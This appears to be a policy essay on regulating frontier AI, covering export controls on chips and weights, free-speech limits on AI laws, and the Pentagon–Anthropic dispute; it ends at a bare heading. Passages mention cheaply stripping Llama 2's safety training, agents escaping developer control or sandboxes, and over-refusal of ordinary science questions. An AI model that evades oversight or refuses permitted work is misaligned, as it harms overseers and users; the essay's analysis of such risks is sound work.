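### Chips are scarce, but weights are easy to copy

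A frontier training run needs many thousands of specialized chips. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's best ones, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. The finished weights are much easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

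(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^10 bits per second) = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes.

American policy has concentrated on the chips. A Commerce Department rule published on 19 November 2026 extends export controls to remote access, in which a customer abroad rents computing power without having the hardware. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to supply any data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent efficiency, that many chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The rule counts linked data centers together,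 so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several buildings.

The legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it this authority. A data center company could argue that the department needed that bill to pass before it could act.

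Chip controls restrict training much more than use. The terabyte model in the example would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers. A criminal group that stole the weights could run the model and stay far below the limit.

### The export control on weights

The Biden administration tried to control model weights directly in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials said they wanted to keep advanced models away from people who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. A company would have needed a license to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and the government would normally have refused licenses for exports to countries outside a favored group.

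The control did not apply to weights that anyone could download. A company would therefore have needed permission to send controlled weights to a customer in Brazil, but could have published the same weights worldwide without it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control also exempted unpublished models trained with less compute than the most powerful published model, as measured by training compute. These exemptions make some sense if published models are well behind the frontier, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than a free alternative. But they also gave companies a reason to publish their weights to avoid the control.

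The rule also set worldwide limits on chip exports, and the industry objections that FedScoop quotes were about hardware. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The November 2026 chip rule formally rescinded it, leaving no American export control written specifically for model weights.

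The government can still act against a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. That order relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies and one meant to keep exports from reaching foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the 2025 rule, companies could at least read the threshold in advance.

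In October 2026, China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The criteria for covered models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on certain rankings (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). The proposal would not restrict access over the internet. It is unclear what counts as exporting a model, because interim registration rules refer to sales, licenses and changes of ownership, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Developers normally attach a license when they publish weights, so the rules could cover open release even though they don't mention it.

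### Should developers be free to publish weights?

No American law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a frontier model's weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the models present systemic risk. A developer that publishes in Europe or California may have to assess and report the danger first, but can then publish the weights.

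The case for restriction is that a published model cannot be recalled and its safeguards are easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, a single decision to publish it could make that help available to anyone with two servers.

Supporters of open weights point out that researchers can study a model properly only if they can look inside it, and that a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Open weights also protect free expression, because no official or executive can change what a downloaded model writes or turn it off. At the G7 summit in June 2026, French President Macron warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between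 U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

They also argue that American restrictions would achieve little while Chinese companies publish strong models. In July 2026 the US government's testing center judged GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, comparable overall to an American one released about six months earlier. As with licensing, this objection is weaker for a model well ahead of its foreign rivals, and it would be weaker still if China restricted its own releases.

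Developers may be able to make some models safer to publish by filtering their training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small models on text from which they had removed material useful for biological weapons. Extensive attempts to retrain the models failed to add this knowledge, and the filtering caused no obvious loss of general ability. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and filtering may work less well for hacking, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

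### How far the old cases carry over

The nuclear case supports controlling chips, but chip controls weaken over time. A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material however clever its designer is, while better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed to build an AI system with a given ability. Chip controls therefore delay the spread of that ability, and officials will have to keep revising them.

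The best argument for secrecy about AI research is that a leaked training method reduces the number of chips needed, whereas Morland's article did not reduce the need for fissile material. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying such research. Still, thousands of people around the world work on training methods, and many of them would rediscover a classified one or publish their own. Encryption controls failed even though far fewer people worked in that field. A born-secret rule for AI would also let the government silence researchers who found faults in models that its own agencies used.

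Published weights don't closely fit the comparison. Readers of Morland's article still faced the hardest part of building a bomb, but someone who downloads weights gets the result of the expensive work, as if Khan's drawings had come with the enriched uranium. Encryption is also an imperfect comparison, because PGP mainly protected the people who used it, while a model that can break into computers threatens other people. A lone programmer could write PGP, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a government has a realistic chance to act before its release. After release, copies would already be in circulation, as they were when prosecutors investigated Zimmermann over PGP.

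This supports a narrow exception to open publication. The approval requirement proposed earlier for weights that screening flags as dangerous should apply only if the model adds substantially to what people can already download. The restriction should lapse once comparable weights are public, so that developers don't need permission to release something harmless or already common.

The biology rules would be hard to copy directly for frontier AI, because its developers don't depend on federal grants. DNA screening is a more useful model, since it can stop someone from making a weapon regardless of which AI system advised them. It would work better if Congress extended it to private buyers. But cyberattacks require no special materials that could be screened, so securing model weights matters more for preventing them.

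Fuchs and Khan were both insiders, and a frontier laboratory has hundreds of employees who might be bribed or threatened. SB 53 and similar laws require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but set no minimum standard. Congress could require the largest developers to limit how many people can copy a complete set of weights, to have two people approve each copy, and to cap the speed at which data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A company could still publish its own model later.

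Governments should be more cautious about vetting staff. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. His opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb was among the original charges against him. If AI employees need background checks, the criteria should be public and exclude political opinions, and anyone who fails should be able to appeal to a judge.

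## Regulating risk without regulating speech

The legal disputes over *The Progressive* and encryption both ended before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the government may restrict dangerous technical knowledge. Judges will therefore have little direct precedent when they decide whether frontier AI laws violate the First Amendment, which bars American governments from abridging freedom of speech.

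A law on frontier AI can affect speech in several ways. A duty to publish a safety framework compels the developer to speak. A limit on releasing source code or weights may restrict the developer's speech, if code and weights count as speech. A limit on dangerous answers restricts what a model writes and what its users can read. Users have rights even when the writer has none. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it didn't have to decide whether a foreign government had any.

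### How strictly courts review a law

A law that burdens speech can still be valid. Judges first choose how strictly to review it, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that this choice can decide the case.

| Review | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts or compels speech because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
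| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as noise | An important interest, and a burden on speech not much greater than that interest requires |
| *Central Hudson* | The law regulates commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The law makes a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

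*Central Hudson* (1980) was about an electric utility's advertising. *Zauderer* (1985) involved a lawyer who told clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but national security can justify a limit on content. In 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding review to a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups expert advice, and upheld the ban even for advice about peaceful activities.

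Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops expression before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing expression based on its content. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove its case there. In 2002 the Court held that a city doesn't need those safeguards for permits that don't depend on content, such as permits for large gatherings in a park.

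### Making developers publish

Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most laws that made businesses disclose facts. The Supreme Court made this less certain in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled against the law 5–4, partly because abortion was a controversial topic. It added that California could run its own information campaign.

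The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California wanted social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement, though Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court seemed willing to let a state require companies to publish their existing policies. In another case that year, the court blocked a California law that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, even though the state would have kept those assessments confidential.

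*xAI v. Bonta* is an early test for AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as where the data came from, whether it includes personal information, and whether it was bought or licensed. xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued in December 2025, arguing that California wanted to expose bias in the data and so influence the output of its model, Grok.

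On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested a plan to censor models. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which helps people choose between products, because a consumer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. But he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later if the evidence showed that the summaries did little for consumers.

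xAI has asked the Ninth Circuit for strict scrutiny, while California wants the lenient test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports California, and its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that users need this information as consumers and as citizens. At the hearing on 18 November the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their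 training data?*, reports.

xAI also claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, doubts this, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted fairly general summaries without apparent difficulty. The same claim would be weaker against SB 53 because of its redaction rules.

### Facts, forecasts and audits

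A ruling on California's climate laws may matter more for SB 53 than the training-data case. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company can measure its own emissions fairly directly, but it can only forecast its future losses from climate change.

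SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts about their product, namely a model's intended uses, its languages and the company's existing safety policy. It also requires a summary of the model's catastrophic risk, which is a judgment about a disputed danger. A developer that doesn't believe loss of control is a real danger could object to discussing it in public. California can answer that the developer reports its own assessment and is free to call the risk negligible.

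The loose standards that weaken SB 53 as a safety law also make it easier to defend in court. If officials used the FRONTIER Act to dictate what a framework must say about disputed risks, the framework would look more like the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Officials would have a stronger legal position if they asked developers to publish which tests they ran, the results, the safeguards they use and who approved the release. Developers could send their forecasts to the regulator confidentially. The case about children showed that confidentiality doesn't guarantee that a law survives, but the companies in that case had to judge which lawful content was harmful, and a forecast about stolen weights doesn't require that judgment.

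Audits should cause fewer free-speech problems when the auditor examines conduct, such as who can copy the weights or whether anyone switched off the monitoring. The duty to publish the auditor's conclusions is legally doubtful because it makes a company post someone else's criticism of it. The regulator could publish the report instead, much as the Supreme Court suggested in *NIFLA*.

Bans on false statements can also be unconstitutional. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose protection just by being false. Governments can still punish fraud and lies to officials, so the FRONTIER Act's narrow ban should survive a court challenge. Whether SB 53's broader ban would survive depends heavily on its good-faith exception.

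### Are code and weights speech?

Daniel Bernstein, the graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, won in the Ninth Circuit in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority held that his source code was expression, because programmers use code to explain ideas precisely to each other. They found the export license an unlawful prior restraint, since officials had wide discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. But the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion that September. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* isn't binding, although people often cite it as if it were.

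Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting victory. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard. In 2001 a court in New York used similar reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

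These arguments apply better to the programs that train a model than to its weights. A programmer can read source code, but a trillion numbers mean almost nothing to a reader until a computer runs them. However, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a downloaded model gives its users information. A court would probably give weights some protection and then ask why the government wants to restrict them.

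Much therefore depends on why an authority refuses a license. If it blocks the release of weights because the model can hack into power stations, it is regulating what software does, and intermediate scrutiny probably applies. If it refuses because the model explains virology too well, a court could treat the refusal as content licensing and require the safeguards from the film case. The approval rule proposed earlier for flagged weights would then be flawed, because an official could block publication by not answering. Congress could fix this by setting a short deadline, after which the authority would have to persuade a judge to block publication.

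A license to train a model is easier to defend because the developer hasn't published anything yet. That defense would become doubtful if officials based permission on the political balance of the training data.

### Who is speaking when a model answers?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove posts. The majority wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive, but did not decide whether this is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, asked whether a company that leaves those choices to AI is still expressing its own view.

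Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should generally protect what models write. They accepted that a model has no rights, but argued that its creators may have some and that its users have a right to read its answers and use them in their own speech. Peter Salib disagreed in 2024. He argued that a model's answers don't communicate its developer's ideas, because the model can produce almost any sentence, including many the developer has never thought of and would reject. He thought the answers aren't the user's speech either, just as a librarian's answer isn't the speech of the person who asked. Salib still thought rules on outputs could burden what people say and read, and that courts should protect people from this, though less strictly than if the outputs were protected speech.

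xAI's lawsuit against Colorado shows how much this dispute matters. Colorado's original AI Act would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It made an exception for efforts to increase diversity. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI treats Grok's output as its own speech and argues that the law would force it to promote the state's views on racial justice. The company says compliance would mean redesigning or retraining Grok, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It also claims that the law burdens users' right to receive information, as Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, points out.

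Both sides of the scholarly dispute can cite xAI's description of Grok. In its complaint, xAI says that engineers choose what goes into the training data, which sounds like editing. It also says that models learn patterns "without being explicitly programmed with human-defined rules", which supports Salib. The company's claim is weakest when an employer uses Grok to screen résumés, one of the uses listed in the complaint. An employer who rejects an applicant because of race can't defend the decision as free speech, and using a language model to make the decision shouldn't change that.

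No court has ruled on these claims. In April 2026 Colorado agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after a judge decides whether to block it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that violations before then will go unpunished. In May Colorado passed a replacement law, which relies more on notices to consumers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI can wait to challenge it until 28 days after the state finishes writing the rules, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). The state attorney general scheduled a hearing on those rules for 26 October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

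Other cases have not settled the question either. In the lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, Judge Conway said in 2025 that she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' rights. xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate nude images of real people. In September 2026, a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

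Volokh and his co-authors argue more convincingly for users' rights than for creators' rights. A person who asks a model about abortion or immigration needs protection from a government that dislikes the answer, whether or not anyone at the company had thought of that answer first. Developers may regret winning the argument about creators, because if Grok's answers are xAI's own statements, a person falsely described as a criminal in one of them can more easily hold xAI responsible.

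### Suspending a model that people use

Governments can sometimes shut down an outlet for speech for reasons unrelated to speech. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok, an app with 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data.

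An emergency order that stops a model from attacking other computers but leaves it able to answer questions should be easy to defend against a free-speech challenge. An order that stops all its answers because a few could help someone make a weapon is harder to justify, since millions of people would lose access to lawful information. The government would have to show why a filter or a narrower restriction wouldn't work.

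The FRONTIER Act's timetable could also cause trouble. In the earlier example, the developer waited 43 days to get to court, and a judge who saw the order as a limit on content would probably find that far too slow. Congress should let developers and users bring free-speech claims as soon as an order takes effect.

### Defining the harm instead of the topic

The safest way to draft a rule is to define the danger by physical or financial damage and by how the model causes it, as section 2 of the FRONTIER Act mostly does. Suppose a model writes a furious essay about the police, and 60 people die in a riot after millions share it. The deaths exceed the bill's threshold, but the essay creates no catastrophic risk under the bill because it didn't help anyone build a weapon, and the model didn't commit a crime on its own or escape its developer's control.

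The U.S. House of Representatives text also usefully excludes "the loss of value of equity" from its definition of property. If a model's harsh analysis of a bank wiped $5 billion off its share price, that loss wouldn't count. But the definition includes intangible property, and a company might argue that this covers its reputation. That could matter if an agent escaped its developer's control and published something embarrassing. Congress should exclude reputational harm too.

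Officials can also enforce rules on security and conduct without judging opinions. A regulator can require two people to approve each copy of the weights, or check that an agent stays inside its sandbox, without reading anything the model writes about politics. Congress could expressly ban the use of any power under the Act to require, punish or discourage lawful opinions. The ban should cover verifiers as well as officials, since a verifier could otherwise make a good report conditional on changes to a model's politics. It should also protect mistaken opinions, or an official could get around the ban by calling an unwelcome view misinformation.

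### A biology answer from public sources

The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and the model assembles a 12-step plan from 30 published papers. Every fact in the plan is public, but nobody has put the steps together before.

To use the exclusion, the developer would have to point to a source, other than an AI model, that contains the plan in "substantially similar form". It would argue that the 30 papers together are such a source, and singular words in federal statutes do normally include the plural. But a court would more likely look for something close to the whole plan, because the requirement of similar form would have little effect if scattered facts were enough.

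| What the model provides | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| A textbook account of how viruses infect cells | Yes |
| A summary that closely matches a published review article | Yes |
| The 12-step plan from 30 scattered papers | Probably not |
| An explanation of why the user's own experiment failed | No, unless someone has published very similar advice |
| An answer available only from another AI model | No, until someone posts it elsewhere |

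Even without the exclusion, the plan is a catastrophic risk only if the answer contributes materially to a foreseeable risk of harm above the bill's threshold. A trial with a harmless stand-in task could help show whether it does. If four of 100 novices succeeded with a search engine and five with the model, the model's assembly of the facts would add very little. If 30 succeeded with the model, it would be hard to claim that the public already had the same help.

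Under the row about other AI models, a developer can't rely on the fact that anyone could download a free model and get the same answer. The drafters may have wanted to stop one careless release from lowering the standard for everyone. This restriction is reasonable for a company choosing its safeguards, but the approval rule proposed earlier for weights should not copy it.

The bill doesn't forbid any particular answer, but a nervous developer might still block every question about viruses. That would hurt students and doctors more than a determined attacker, who could look for the information in a library. Congress could require developers to publish how often their filters refuse ordinary scientific questions. The refusal rate is a fact about the product, so requiring its disclosure should qualify for one of the more lenient tests.

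### Europe and harmful manipulation

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive and impart information, but allows limits that American courts might reject. A limit must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as national security or public safety, and be necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, so a court weighs the harm the limit prevents against the harm it does to expression. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a matching right, which binds the Commission when it enforces the AI Act.

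European judges can allow prior restraint, but they examine it very carefully. In the 1980s British courts stopped newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the initial ban but found that Britain had violated Article 10 by keeping it in place after the book came out in the United States. Europe therefore has its own version of the public-information exclusion, which judges apply by assessing whether a restriction is proportionate instead of relying on a definition.

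The EU's Code of Practice describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large numbers of people or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The danger is real. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the models persuaded people largely by giving them many factual claims, as a good teacher or campaigner might.

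The Code's use of the word "persuasion" is therefore a problem, because the word also covers open argument. Suppose one party offers a chatbot that openly argues for leaving the European Union, and another runs 10,000 fake accounts posing as voters' neighbors. Both could change many votes, but only the second deceives people about who is talking to them. An order to stop the impersonation would probably be proportionate, but an order to make the first chatbot less convincing would be censorship. The Commission should state publicly that harmful manipulation means concealing identity, deliberately deceiving people or exploiting a vulnerable person, and that it never depends on the conclusion a model argues for.

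### China's approval rules

China requires developers to satisfy officials about political content before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, such services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By spring 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered more than 300 services.

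A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical tests for these rules. A company had to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, then test the model on a random sample of at least 300. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The standard also required a set of permitted questions, including some on China's history and political system, and the model could refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so a model that refused everything would fail. A national standard that replaced this one in November 2025 keeps much of the approach.

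China's procedures resemble those in Western proposals, with registration, prescribed tests and a passing threshold. But China's list of dangers includes political opinions, and its companies have no realistic way to challenge that list in court. An American verifier could run the same kind of refusal test on questions about nerve agents without limiting political debate, provided that nobody could add subjects to the test for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act does not let the Under Secretary rewrite the definition of catastrophic risk, and Congress should preserve that limit.

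## Keeping the regulator from controlling information

China publishes its political tests for AI models. A democratic government could influence what models tell people without writing any such test, because it buys from AI companies, can investigate them and often talks to their executives.

### Pressure without a censorship law

A government can use its contracts to require AI models to give certain kinds of answers. Developers prefer to maintain one model, so a change they make for a government customer may reach all their other users. An official can also pressure a developer by threatening an investigation, which costs the company money and worries its investors even if it finds no wrongdoing.

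Selective enforcement is harder to spot. If six developers file incident reports a day late and the regulator fines only the one whose model criticizes the president, the fine looks lawful because that company did break the rule. An official can also privately ask a developer to change what its model says. Such a request puts pressure on the developer when the official's office can suspend a model, even if the official never mentions that power.

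Suppose a deputy in the new federal AI office phones a developer whose safety repairs are overdue. The deputy says the office has been patient, then adds that the model's answers about the president's tariffs seem unfair. A week later the developer adjusts the model, though the government has issued no order and written nothing down.

### What the Supreme Court forbids, and what plaintiffs can prove

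The main rule is that US officials may criticize an opinion and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not threaten a company with their legal powers to punish or suppress that opinion. It comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's frontier AI office from January 2027. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that in 2018 she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

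To tell a threat from persuasion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Courts might well find that the deputy's call was a threat. But the remedy can be weak. Despite the NRA's victory, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was illegal.

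Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The plaintiffs had not shown that a particular official's pressure had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. Some platforms had started removing similar posts before the officials contacted them.

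That kind of proof would be even harder to find for an AI model. People whose posts disappear usually notice, but a user who gets a milder answer about tariffs has nothing to compare it with. The developer may also have changed many other things in the same update. The developer could sue on its own behalf, but it would still need the regulator's goodwill afterwards.

### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay for removing the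 model. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025.

The administration argues that agencies need accurate tools and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for a developer's politics. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Google had stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people in February 2024 after errors of this kind, and apologized. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it lets vendors show compliance by disclosing a model's instructions and test results instead of its weights.

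Critics object that the order's examples of dogma, such as diversity programs and critical race theory, all come from one political side. A model that flattered the administration would also break the rule, but vendors can guess that officials would be less likely to pursue that complaint.

In 2013, the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups receiving federal AIDS money to adopt a policy against prostitution. It held that the government may choose what its money pays for but can't make recipients profess its views as their own. A condition on the copy of a model that an agency uses is therefore fairly safe legally, but a condition on the version the public uses would be much harder to defend. Agencies could also make neutrality less subjective by publishing a test in which a model answers the same political questions twice, with the parties' names swapped, and the answers are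 compared.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about how the military may use a model, not what the model tells the public, but it has produced an unusually detailed court record of how a government puts pressure on an AI company.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February to accept the department's demand by the 27th, or he would label it a supply chain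 risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March.

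The Pentagon says it never wanted the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier set the limits. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk in military operations even if it has no wish to sabotage them.

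Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

Two courts then reached different results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In its four-page justification, the department said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after the formal designation, the official who wrote that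 memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech, but she left the department free to buy from someone else.

The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation and in April refused to suspend it, giving more weight to the needs of a military at war than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

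The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate it. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But they rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because they thought the company was excluded for refusing the contract terms, not for its public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

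On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling doesn't cover other agencies or contractors' other business.

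The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that software could refuse a lawful task when a commander has no time to work around it. It can address this by choosing another supplier. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic said the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A penalty that large affects what other companies are willing to say. The Washington ruling also leaves the limits of the government's power unclear, because most developers train their models to refuse some requests. Congress should treat a restriction that a vendor discloses as a reason not to buy, and reserve the security label for hidden or hostile interference.

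### A draft law on government pressure

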